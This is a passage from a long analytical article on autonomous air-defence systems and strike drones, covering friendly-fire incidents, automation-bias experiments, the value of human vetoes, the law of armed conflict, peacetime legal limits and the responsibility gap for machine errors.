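The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner correctly. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the recorded data that the plane was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. He had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The inquiry attributed the error to stress and to people fitting what they heard to the attack they expected. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and judged it no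 threat.

The Vincennes crew probably would have held fire if they had deferred to their computer. But its display gave altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare readings under fire to see that the plane was climbing.

People can also misidentify a target they see clearly. In April 1994, American F-15 pilots flew past two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people. The audit office of the US Congress later reviewed the investigations of the incident (GAO, 1997).

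The loss of Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 is harder to classify. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian battery near Tehran shot down the airliner, killing all 176 people aboard. Iranian investigators reported that the crew had moved the battery and failed to realign it, so the bearings on its display were off by more than 100 degrees. They said the airliner appeared to the operator to be coming from the wrong direction, and that he could not reach his commanders and fired without permission. An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, considered the Iranian account incomplete. If it is right, a person decided to fire but relied on an instrument that other people had set up badly.

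The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for an incoming missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Gettysburg also carries Aegis, the system whose layered settings and tested rules looked reassuring in Captain Galluch's simulator. Good controls evidently don't make up for an undertrained crew or faulty equipment.

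### Kuwait and El Paso in 2026

Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait early on 2 March 2026, local time, during the American war with Iran. CENTCOM confirmed the mistake in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), which says Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. All six aviators survived. Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that Congressional Research Service data still listed the losses as friendly fire in September.

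A June report from the Chinese news site Guancha, based on a CBS story, attributes the shootdowns to a Kuwaiti fighter jet rather than the missile battery that "air defences" suggests. If so, a pilot probably made the decision, and the case has little to do with automated fire. CENTCOM said in March that the cause was still under investigation. Until someone publishes the cause, the incident shouldn't count as evidence for or against automation.

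About 21 hours earlier, defenders in Kuwait had made the opposite mistake, failing to stop an Iranian drone that hit a command post at Port Shuaiba and killed six American soldiers. A US Army review found that no radar had detected the drone, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Loudspeakers had announced an all-clear about 20 minutes before the strike. There is no public evidence that the attack affected the later shootdowns, but defenders who wait for certainty can also get people killed.

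In the first of the laser incidents near El Paso, Texas, in February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection used an anti-drone laser near Fort Bliss without coordinating with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to a source quoted by the Associated Press in The Independent's *What to know about the counter drone technology*. The FAA closed the airspace over the city. Sources quoted in CBS News' *Why is the U.S. government exploring using high-energy lasers* said the laser brought down at least one party balloon, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that it hit nothing.

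The second incident is better established. On 26 February the military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock that lawmakers said belonged to Customs and Border Protection. In a joint statement, the agencies acknowledged the shot and described the drone as "seemingly threatening". None of these accounts suggests that software chose the target.

In March, the Pentagon and the FAA agreed to test the lasers in New Mexico (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). By September, the military claimed to have downed 11 drones in under two weeks (CBS News, *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*).

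### Sorting the cases by cause

Most of the accidents had several causes.

| Case | Who or what misclassified the target | Failed identification signal | Poor coordination | Deference to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The crew, against correct data | Crew linked a military code to the airliner | No link to civilian air traffic control | No |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | The fighter pilots, by sight | Yes | Yes | No |
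| Tornado, 2003 | The software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Software or crews (accounts differ) | Unclear | Yes, including an ambiguous order | Yes |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | The operator, using misaligned equipment | None reported | Lost contact with commanders | Partly |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | The ship's crew | Failed equipment contributed | Yes | Unclear |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
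| Border Protection drone, 2026 | Apparently people | Unclear | Yes | No evidence |

These are famous cases rather than a representative sample, so counting them proves little. Still, poor coordination appears in nearly every row, while deference to the machine is clear in only two, both of them Patriot shootdowns in the same two weeks. The accident record contains less evidence of automation bias than people often imply by citing those shootdowns as typical of automated air defence.

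Some of the causes can also be fixed at any level of autonomy. A working transponder would probably have saved the Tornado whether a person or a computer fired, and a phone call might have saved the border drone.

### Experiments on following and checking a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, applied the idea to weapons in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argued that time pressure can make the bias worse, which is plausible because checking an answer takes much longer than accepting it.

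One of the clearest measurements of how well people supervise automation comes from a civilian experiment. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students do a simulated flying task. All of them had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed only 59 per cent of the problems it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of them. When the aid told students to do something that the gauges contradicted, they did it about 65 per cent of the time.

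*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), by Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments on decisions closer to those in drone strikes. More than 500 people saw a rapid series of images labelled as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which label a particular image had and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot, which the researchers had told them could be wrong, then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

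People are sometimes right to change their minds when software disagrees with them. A person who is right 70 per cent of the time should usually defer to software that is right 95 per cent of the time, unless they have information that the software lacks. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a picture to rely on. A Patriot operator may be in a similar position, because almost everything the operator knows about a track comes through the same radar and computer.

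*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) examined who defers to AI advice. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft, and could revise their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them worse supervisors than no course. Whether they would is very uncertain, because the participants were members of the public who were not under attack and lost nothing by being wrong.

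The effort needed to correct an error also matters. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. The task did not involve weapons, but the finding is worrying for any display that lets operators accept a suggestion with one tap but requires a form or a call to headquarters to reject it.

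Supervising several weapons at once can also overload an operator. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulation in which one operator redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight towards urgent targets. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and lost track of the situation. Performance tended to fall once an operator was busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. The missiles flew themselves, so the limit came from the number of decisions the operator had to make.

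More recent field trials seem to contradict this, but they involved a different kind of task. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker studied people commanding swarms of flying and ground robots in an American military research programme. The commanders' estimated workload crossed the overload threshold only briefly. But they mostly assigned tasks to the group, such as surveying a building. Judging every target separately is much more like the job in the Navy experiment. A person who can comfortably command a hundred drones may therefore well be unable to check what a dozen of them are about to hit.

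### Whether a human veto is worth having

Hawley doubts that a nominal approval adds much. American rules have long required "positive human control" over air defence, but he complains that this can mean little more than a "warm body" at the console in practice. In his view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is effectively fully automated. He quotes an American general's description of the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose the skill to step in when they seldom practise it.

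The opposing argument is that some errors are so obvious that even a bored person would catch them. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because he thought a real attack would have involved far more. He was using common sense about the world beyond the sensor data, which is the main thing a person can add to an automated system.

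The two sides are partly arguing about different numbers. Suppose a share e of the software's proposed shots are wrong. The person vetoes a share c of the wrong ones, and also a share v of the right ones by mistake. If F is the harm from a wrong shot and M the harm from failing to make a right one, then a veto is worth having when:

c × e × F > v × (1 − e) × M

In the 2003 war, 2 of 11 engagements were wrong. If, to use invented figures, crews had vetoed half of the wrong engagements and 5 per cent of the correct ones, they would on average have saved one friendly aircraft and let through about 0.5 ballistic missiles. Most people would accept that trade unless the missile was heading for a crowded barracks.

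In a long drone campaign, 1,000 proposed shots might include only one wrong one. With the same crew, the veto would prevent half a mistaken shot on average and let through about 50 drones. It would be worth having only if a wrong shot did at least 100 times as much harm as a drone that got through. A wrong shot easily could if it hit a full airliner and many of the drones were decoys, but almost certainly would not if it hit a friendly surveillance drone.

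About half of the vehicles flagged by the strike drone searching the town were civilian. The same veto would stop about ten wrong attacks for each military truck it let escape, so it would be worth having even if hitting a civilian van mattered only a tenth as much as missing a truck. A veto is usually more valuable in that attack than over the air base, because the surroundings are more cluttered and a delay does less harm. It would also be very valuable to a defender with airliners overhead.

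All of this depends on c. In the Skitka experiment, people resisted about a third of the wrong instructions. No operator successfully vetoed either Patriot shootdown. If an operator approves twenty tracks in 15 seconds, c may be close to zero, in which case approval adds delay but no protection. Accident records are a biased guide to c, though, because there is usually no inquiry when a crew correctly holds fire. Hawley mentions close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, but nobody seems to have counted them.

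Human checks do not reliably improve on the machine, even in calmer settings. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the argument for a veto fairly well. A person should have the power to stop the shot when they have information that the software lacks, such as a flight schedule or a call from a neighbouring unit. They are less useful for checking the same information the software has already used.

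Training can probably raise c. Hawley wants crews to practise on hard cases and learn from experience when to trust the software. After 2003 the US Army started teaching Patriot operators to question tracks, but as of 2017 Hawley was still seeing similar mistakes in tests that departed from the script. But he thinks automatic fire is clearly necessary against a saturation attack, when operators who distrust the system too much could do as much damage as those who trust it blindly.

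### Why attack errors leave fewer records

Nearly all the well-documented accidents happened in defence, or at least in the policing of airspace. Such accidents are easier to investigate, so the pattern doesn't mean that defence is more dangerous. When a battery shoots down a friendly jet or an airliner, the victims are identified, the wreckage often falls where investigators can reach it, and an ally or another government demands an explanation. The inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, for example, had the jet's flight recorder and wreckage, as well as witnesses from both countries.

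A strike drone usually destroys itself on territory that its owner doesn't control. If jamming has cut the link, there may be no video of the last few seconds. The attacker has little reason to disclose a mistake, and the defender may find it hard to prove that software, rather than a pilot, chose the target. The Zaporizhzhia attack is an exception because the drone crashed in a Ukrainian-held city with its computer still readable. The ten quadcopters reportedly sent to the front near Bakhmut are more typical, because nobody could watch their video.

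Defenders have also used automatic modes for much longer, so there has been more time for accidents to happen. A simple count of accidents would make defence look worse than attack, even if each autonomous attack were far more likely to hit the wrong target. The defensive record also has gaps, because investigators examine the loss of a crewed aircraft much more thoroughly than the loss of a friendly drone or a burst of gunfire that lands on a farm.

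A fair comparison of defence and attack would need to show how many engagements there were in each role, how much the software decided in each engagement, and how many engagements hit the wrong target. The 2003 Patriot figures come close to this for one weapon over 30 days. No military has published anything similar for autonomous strike drones.

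## What the law of armed conflict requires of interceptors and strike drones

Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the modern rules on targeting, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". An officer who sets the air base's guns to automatic is therefore attacking the incoming drones in the legal sense, and has the same duties as a pilot who sends a strike drone to look for a truck, though defenders may find these duties easier to meet.

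According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the definition also applies to any warfare on land, at sea or in the air that may affect civilians on land. The ICRC adds that special air-warfare rules govern only attacks on targets in the air and the protection of aircraft. Wreckage that falls on a house therefore comes under the same general rules as a bomb.

Russia, China and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, but the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not. The core targeting rules still bind non-parties as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. The ILA American Branch (2015), a body of international lawyers in the United States, notes that all states widely apply these rules, although experts debate the scope of some definitions. It is less clear that customary law requires weapons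 reviews, which the United States carries out under its own policy.

### Identifying a lawful target

The principle of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. A hostile military drone is a lawful target, so the main danger for an interceptor crew is mistaking something else for one. An honest mistake isn't automatically unlawful. Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, according to *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel's report on a 2016 meeting of about 20 experts. The test is what people could reasonably have known at the time.

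A gun crew with six seconds' warning can't check much, so the law requires less of them. Their superiors have more time, and can close the airspace or share flight plans with the battery beforehand. Iran, for example, had left its airspace open to civilian flights when one of its crews shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. Article 58 separately requires states to protect civilians under their control against the effects of attacks, as the Swedish organisation Diakonia explains, and closing the airspace is a plausible way to do that.

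Distinction doesn't cover every mistaken shot. The Patriot crew that killed two British airmen in 2003 did not break this rule, because the airmen were not civilians. Armies have strong reasons to prevent friendly fire, but most of them come from outside the law of armed conflict.

The law is unsettled on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Article 50 presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, yet nearly every targeting decision involves some doubt. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as a particular threshold, and they offer a more careful framework for thinking about uncertainty. Any plausible standard would rule out using the imagined classifier in the district where only 49 per cent of its flags were right, though the same software might well be acceptable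 at the front, where 98 per cent were right.

A human operator doesn't guarantee distinction either. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Deadly drones* (2025) documents attacks by drone operators on people on bicycles, in private cars, on public buses and in ambulances. It concludes that the operators' targeting violated distinction and precaution, and that some attacks may have been war crimes. Targeting by software that reliably excluded bicycles and ambulances would have complied better with the law, but nobody has shown that such software works in combat.

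Soldiers can also become unlawful targets. Article 41 protects those who clearly express an intention to surrender and those whose wounds have left them unable to defend themselves. It applies when the attacker recognises this or should recognise it in the circumstances. Artillery crews often can't see a surrender, and states have not banned artillery for that reason. But a drone searching for targets may have its camera on a soldier until impact. If a pilot watching the video should have noticed raised hands, it is hard to see why a commander could avoid the duty by choosing software that can't detect them.

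Supporters of autonomous drones could reply that the commander, like an artillery crew, cannot see the soldier. That argument is more convincing for a barrage against a trench than for a drone that picks out one man and follows him. The problem mostly doesn't arise for interceptors, because the drones they target have nobody aboard who could surrender. But if the guns can also engage crewed aircraft, the gun crew has to consider Article 42, which protects people parachuting from an aircraft in distress.

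### Shooting down a drone over a city

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for comparing the two. Suppose a drone with a 50-kilogram warhead is crossing a suburb on its way to a block of flats, where it would kill four people on average. The defenders have one interceptor with an 80 per cent chance of a hit, and the wreckage from a hit over the suburb would kill 0.5 people on average. If they wait until the drone crosses a river, the wreckage would kill nobody, but the chance of a hit would fall to 60 per cent. These figures are invented and ignore any harm from an interceptor that misses.

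| Choice | Expected deaths from wreckage | Expected deaths at the flats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Fire over the suburb | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Wait for the river | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Firing over the suburb saves 2.8 lives on average compared with holding fire. If a third of such drones were decoys that killed nobody, all the totals would fall by a third and the ranking would stay the same.

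However, the proportionality rule compares the harm that the attack itself may cause, here the 0.4 expected deaths from wreckage, with the attack's military advantage, rather than comparing these totals directly. That advantage would be obvious if the drone were heading for a barracks or a radar, but this one is heading for flats and will destroy itself within a minute, so shooting it down does little to weaken the enemy's forces. On a strict reading, 0.4 expected deaths might be excessive compared with almost no military advantage, and the crew would have to let the drone through.

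This result is hard to avoid by arguing that the drone had already put people in the city in danger, so the wreckage adds nothing. The drone was only passing over residents of the suburb, and intercepting it moves some of the danger from the flats to their homes.

United24 Media's *How Russia Weaponized the Trolley Problem Against Ukraine’s Air Defenses*, which takes Ukraine's side, criticises Russia for blaming the defenders when debris kills civilians. Whoever launches a drone at a block of flats bears most of the moral blame for the resulting deaths. But one side's violation does not release the other from its duties towards civilians, so the air-defence crew still has to consider where the wreckage will fall.

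### Whether saving civilians is a military advantage

A more promising solution is to count the lives saved as part of the military advantage. The experts in Gisel's report disagreed about this. Several thought that preventing attacks on civilians should count, because protecting civilians may be the whole purpose of a campaign. They gave the example of a low-ranking fighter about to carry out an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Killing him might bring little military gain in the narrow sense, so if the lives saved didn't count, even slight civilian harm could make the strike on him unlawful.

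A few experts doubted that such an advantage was "military", and some thought that protecting people from violence was closer to policing. They also worried about where the argument would lead. One objection was that an attacker could not conceivably accept 3,000 to 4,000 incidental casualties to stop a plot of that kind. Others warned against weighing a state's own civilians against the enemy's, since the law does not distinguish between them.

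In *Civilian Protection as an Element of Military Advantage in Determining Proportionality* (Lieber Institute, 2024), former US Army lawyer Jeffrey Lovitky argues that the proportionality test should include the civilian lives an attack saves. The harm side of the comparison covers only the deaths an attack causes, so the deaths it prevents must count as military advantage or not at all. Several states already count the security of their attacking forces as military advantage, and Lovitky thinks it would be perverse to value soldiers' safety above that of civilians. The Pentagon's law of war manual lets commanders consider "civilians at risk if the attack is not taken", but does not specify how this enters the comparison.

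This argument seems stronger for interceptors than for the attacks in Gaza that Lovitky discusses. He would give weight to killing even a single Hamas operative near the border because of what Hamas might do to Israeli civilians later. Stopping a drone already heading for a block of flats involves much less prediction, so the advantage is easier to call concrete and direct. The worry about favouring one's own civilians is also weaker, since the people whom falling wreckage could hit usually live in the same city as the people in the flats.

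An attacker can sometimes use the same argument, for instance when a strike drone destroys a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town. The experts generally agreed that, similarly, destroying a tank brings a greater advantage when it is about to fire on one's own troops, and could then justify more civilian harm. The imminent threat can affect how much harm is acceptable, but it does not change how closely a person must control the weapon.

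Many of the experts rejected giving extra weight to the safety of the attacker's own troops in pre-planned operations. If an attacker could count the safety of troops it had chosen to put at risk, sending more soldiers would make more civilian deaths acceptable. A few disagreed and would count troops' safety in any attack. Autonomous drones could reduce the conflict between protecting troops and sparing civilians, because a commander can lose an uncrewed drone without losing a pilot.

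Good defences can also make it harder to justify attacking the people who launch drones. Suppose a crew in a residential building is about to launch ten drones, each of which would kill four people if it got through. Killing the crew would save 40 people in an undefended city, but only about four if interceptors stopped 90 per cent of the drones. *Defenses*, an article in the Texas Law Review, discusses scholars who conclude that effective defences should limit the force a defender may use. It cautions that stricter limits could discourage states from investing in defences. Its main example is Iron Dome, which reportedly stopped 84 per cent of its targets in 2012 and 91 per cent in 2014.

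### Precautions before and after launch

Even a proportionate attack is unlawful if the attacker neglected a feasible precaution. In the city example, waiting to fire until the target is over the river would remove the danger from wreckage but raise total expected deaths from 1.2 to 1.6. The crew therefore has good reason to fire over the suburb. Waiting would be better if the chance of a hit over the river were more than 70 per cent. The law allows this comparison because what is feasible depends on humanitarian as well as military considerations.

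Software is faster than a person at calculating where a gun's rounds and a drone's wreckage will fall, and there may be only a few seconds to act. An automated gun with an accurate map of where people were could hold fire while either would land on a school. Automation can therefore be a precaution in air defence as well as a source of danger, but someone has to supply the map and decide how much risk to people on the ground to accept.

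Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. An officer watching the guns can do this until they fire. After a strike drone loses its link, nothing more can become apparent to its crew, so on a very literal reading they might have no further duty to cancel or suspend the attack.

It makes more sense to put the burden on the decision to launch, since Article 57 also requires attackers to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. Forces already fire long-range missiles they can't recall, but usually at fixed targets. A truck's status can change much more quickly. Its crew may abandon it, medics may start using it to carry the wounded, or a family may take it to escape. A commander who could have used a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable would find it hard to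 justify sending one that nobody could call back.

Jamming is harder to classify. According to *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, an operation with violent effects can count as an attack even if its means aren't violent. If defenders jam an armed drone knowing that it will probably crash into houses, the rules on attacks plausibly apply much as if they had shot it down. If they expect it to land harmlessly, the jamming may not be an attack, but Article 57 still requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations. Defenders who feed a drone false satellite signals may be able to influence where it goes, so they have more reason to consider where it will land than defenders who only cut its link.

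### Whether a person has to make these judgements

The treaty's wording supports the view that people must apply these rules. Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a machine can't have legal duties. Proportionality also requires someone to weigh two unlike things, expected civilian harm and anticipated military advantage. Lawyers usually test that judgement by asking what a reasonable military commander would have decided. The ICRC says drone operators and their chain of command are accountable for obeying the rules, however far they are from the target.

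Some military lawyers argue that the law binds commanders but leaves the method open. On their reading, Article 57 prescribes an analysis, which software may one day carry out as well as people or better. The American position is more cautious. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), it holds that existing law already requires human judgement on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but that no fixed level of control suits every weapon.

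In the same article, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani suggest that a defensive counter-drone system in a high-threat environment may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a complex urban setting. This is reasonable, but the two cases differ in role, threat and surroundings, so the comparison doesn't show that the role makes the difference.

A commander can judge an attack in advance only if the possible outcomes are similar enough. Suppose a strike drone may attack any one of 20 trucks in a town. Nineteen have no civilians nearby, but the other is by a school, and attacking it would kill 30 people there. If the drone is equally likely to choose any truck, the expected number of deaths is 1.5. A commander who considered two deaths acceptable for a truck might approve the mission based on that average. But a person choosing the target would refuse to hit the truck by the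 school, and any reasonable commander who knew the drone would choose that truck would refuse to approve the mission.

The law doesn't clearly require commanders to assess the worst case as well as the average. Such an assessment would be a sensible condition for letting software choose, and requiring it would push commanders to exclude the area around the school. The worst case and the average may be far apart over a city, even though the guns are used for defence, but they are much closer over the empty land around the air base.

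Hasty approvals weaken legal judgement as well as control. Mako and Al-Thani cite reports that Israeli officers took about 20 seconds to approve each target that the Lavender system proposed in Gaza, and that the system had an error rate of 10 per cent. That leaves little time to verify a target's identity and estimate who else is in the building.

### Weapons reviews and changing software

Article 36 requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. They then ask whether it inevitably causes unnecessary suffering, and whether users can aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects. They can approve a weapon with conditions, such as use only in closed airspace. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the results.

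Reviewers of an autonomous weapon have to test how its software behaves as well as what its warhead does. An interceptor whose camera can also track lorries needs a review for ground attack unless its makers have reliably blocked that use. A strike drone might be approved for use over open sea but not in towns. Reviewers also need to know whether the drone crashes or keeps searching for targets after losing its communications link.

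In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli argues that the way a drone swarm combines its members' readings into a decision is a legal choice as well as an engineering one. In one mode, each drone attacks only when its own threshold is met. In another, the followers adopt a leader's decision and therefore its mistakes. Oktenli wants reviewers to be able to state, before the swarm flies, where a person exercises judgement in each mode. Reviewers should also examine the data the swarm relies on, since an enemy could corrupt it gradually without making the swarm's own records look wrong.

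Article 36 reviews work best for weapons that stay the same afterwards. Ukraine retrains its recognition models on footage from the front, and a useful update may be ready long before a slow review is finished. The usual view is that a change needs a new review if it alters what the weapon does, but with a trained classifier this is hard to tell from the change itself. For example, training it on new pictures of camouflaged trucks might help it find trucks but also make it more likely to mistake ambulances for them.

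Repeating the tests after every update would be demanding. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the imagined classifier met the one-in-2,450 error rate needed in the district, testers would have to present it with about 7,300 civilian vehicles, and it would have to flag none of them. The result would apply only to similar vehicles, weather and streets. Interceptors need the same kind of test, with helicopters and airliners in place of vans.

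A weapon that keeps learning in use is even harder to review, because its behaviour may change after the last test. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines AI agents broadly enough to include autonomous weapons, and warns that such agents can change through experience in ways their deployers can't foresee. The simplest remedy is to prevent a weapon from learning during missions and test each new version before release. This would slow the adaptation of both interceptors and strike drones. If an interceptor is updated too late, a new type of strike drone could get through to a city, so quick re-testing is worth funding.

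### When there is no armed conflict

Peacetime rules permit less harm to bystanders than the law of armed conflict does. At about 2 a.m. on 29 May 2026, a Russian-made Geran-2 drone hit a ten-storey building in Galați, a Romanian city near the Ukrainian border, and slightly injured two people. Romania Insider's *Ukraine war* reports that Romania had sent up two F-16s, whose pilots had permission to engage. JURIST's *Romania dispatch* (2026) describes the strike as the first time a Russian drone had injured Romanian civilians in a densely populated area.

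President Nicușor Dan said the pilots held fire because they couldn't destroy the drone without a significant threat to civilians, as Censor.NET reported in *Romanian President Dan explained why military did not shoot down Russian drone*. According to UNIAN, Brigadier General Gheorghe Maxim added that the army had only four minutes, could not fire in a way that affected a neighbouring country's airspace, and needed landowners' consent to install short-range guns in peacetime.

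The defence ministry's spokesman described two different standards, according to the Moldovan site Point.md. He said the army must not create a greater threat than the one it is trying to prevent, which requires comparing the two threats. He also said the law allows fire only if the protection of civilian life and property is guaranteed. The second standard would forbid the interception over the imagined suburb, even though intercepting would save 2.8 lives on average.

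Holding fire over Galați was still reasonable given what the crews probably knew. The drone was at least the 28th to enter Romanian airspace, and the earlier ones had not injured anyone in a densely populated area. If one stray drone in 28 hit a home and killed four people, letting a drone fly on would kill about 0.14 people on average, compared with at least 0.4 from shooting it down over the suburb. On 24 July a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over an uninhabited area, the country's first such interception, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Romania Shoots Down Drone in Its Airspace for First Time, Says President* (2026).

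Outside armed conflict, human rights law generally allows police and soldiers to use lethal force intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Gisel's experts found it very controversial whether the rules on self-defence allow any harm to bystanders, and thought that any harm allowed would be much less than under the law of armed conflict. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. The court objected to killing innocent people aboard to protect people on the ground, but did not object to shooting down an uncrewed aircraft for the same purpose.

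Strike drones face a stricter limit than interceptors because they usually target people or places where people may be. *The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones* argues that an attack must satisfy every body of law that applies to it. One state can't consent to another violating an individual's rights. A drone that attacks anyone who matches a category would almost certainly fail the peacetime test, because it doesn't establish that killing that particular person is unavoidable.

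Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, separately protects civil aircraft. It was added after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people. It requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, but preserves their rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence. *The Legality of Countering Potential Threats Posed by Drones* considers how this applies to counter-drone measures. A military Shahed isn't a civil aircraft, but a delivery drone may be. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a rule written in response to passenger deaths protects a delivery drone.

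Fordoński's *Armed attack under Article 5* reports that up to 30 suspected Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, and that debris fell from those that Polish and allied forces intercepted. The European Policy Centre's *Shooting Down an Enemy Aircraft is Far from Simple Under International Law* argues that Poland could destroy the drones in self-defence because it couldn't know whether they were armed. It concludes otherwise about crewed Russian jets that crossed into Estonia, because their overflight did not by itself amount to an armed attack. Uncertainty about a drone's payload can't be enough on its own, or states could treat any unidentified drone as an attack, but the bombardment of Ukraine that night made it much more reasonable to suspect that these drones were armed.

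Defenders also need authority under domestic law. In the United States, 10 U.S.C. 130i lets the Secretary of Defense authorise personnel to track, jam, seize or destroy drones that threaten certain military facilities and assets. The statute overrides criminal laws that might otherwise forbid interfering with an aircraft or its signals, and it requires coordination with aviation authorities when the action could affect air safety. The laser incidents near El Paso suggest why that coordination matters. The authority to shoot down drones over a base does not extend to attacking their operators with a strike drone.

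Diverted drones can also cause unintended harm in another state. Just Security's *Drones Over Europe* describes three Ukrainian drones that entered Latvia in May 2026, probably because of Russian jamming, one of which exploded at an oil storage site. President Dan suggested that Ukrainian defenders had hit the Galați drone and changed its course. Lawyers disagree about whether such harm breaks the UN Charter's ban on using force against another state. *Drones Over Europe* tentatively supports requiring some form of intent, but leaves open whether recklessness or negligence would be enough.

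If foreseeable harm were enough, the rule could cover Russia when it launches drones near Romania, and Ukraine when it launches drones that Russian jamming may send towards Latvia or fires air-defence missiles near a border to protect its own people. Governments have so far been reluctant to interpret the rule so broadly. After a Ukrainian air-defence missile fell in Poland in 2022, NATO's secretary general said it was not Ukraine's fault and held Russia responsible. No state had formally accused Russia of an unlawful use of force over Galați when the article appeared, although other rules could still make Russia liable for the damage.

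## Who answers when an autonomous drone or interceptor causes unlawful harm

Even when an attack clearly breaks the law, it can be hard to find a person, company or government that has to answer for it. Two hypothetical cases show why.

A strike drone loses its link over a town, searches for military trucks on its own and kills the driver of a delivery van. About half the vehicles its software flags there are civilian, as in the earlier example of the 1,000-vehicle district.

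At the air base, the guns are in automatic mode when an air ambulance with four people aboard strays towards the runway. A clerk at headquarters had the flight plan but didn't pass it on. The software classifies the plane as a drone, the officer doesn't press the stop button in time, and all four die.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. The argument has two premises:

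1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person controlled it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
2. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict and control everything it does.

It follows that nobody can fairly answer for some of the machine's actions. With an ordinary machine, a user who follows the operating manual accepts the results, and the maker answers for defects. Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns traffic patterns and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The maker can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so a particular error needn't be a defect. Matthias thinks it unrealistic to expect society to give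 up such machines.

The second premise only partly fits today's drones. Ukrainian engineers retrain the drones' software on the ground, so if a drone flies with a fixed version, someone could have tested that version. But no test covers every situation, and nobody can tell by inspecting a neural network why it mistook a van for a truck.

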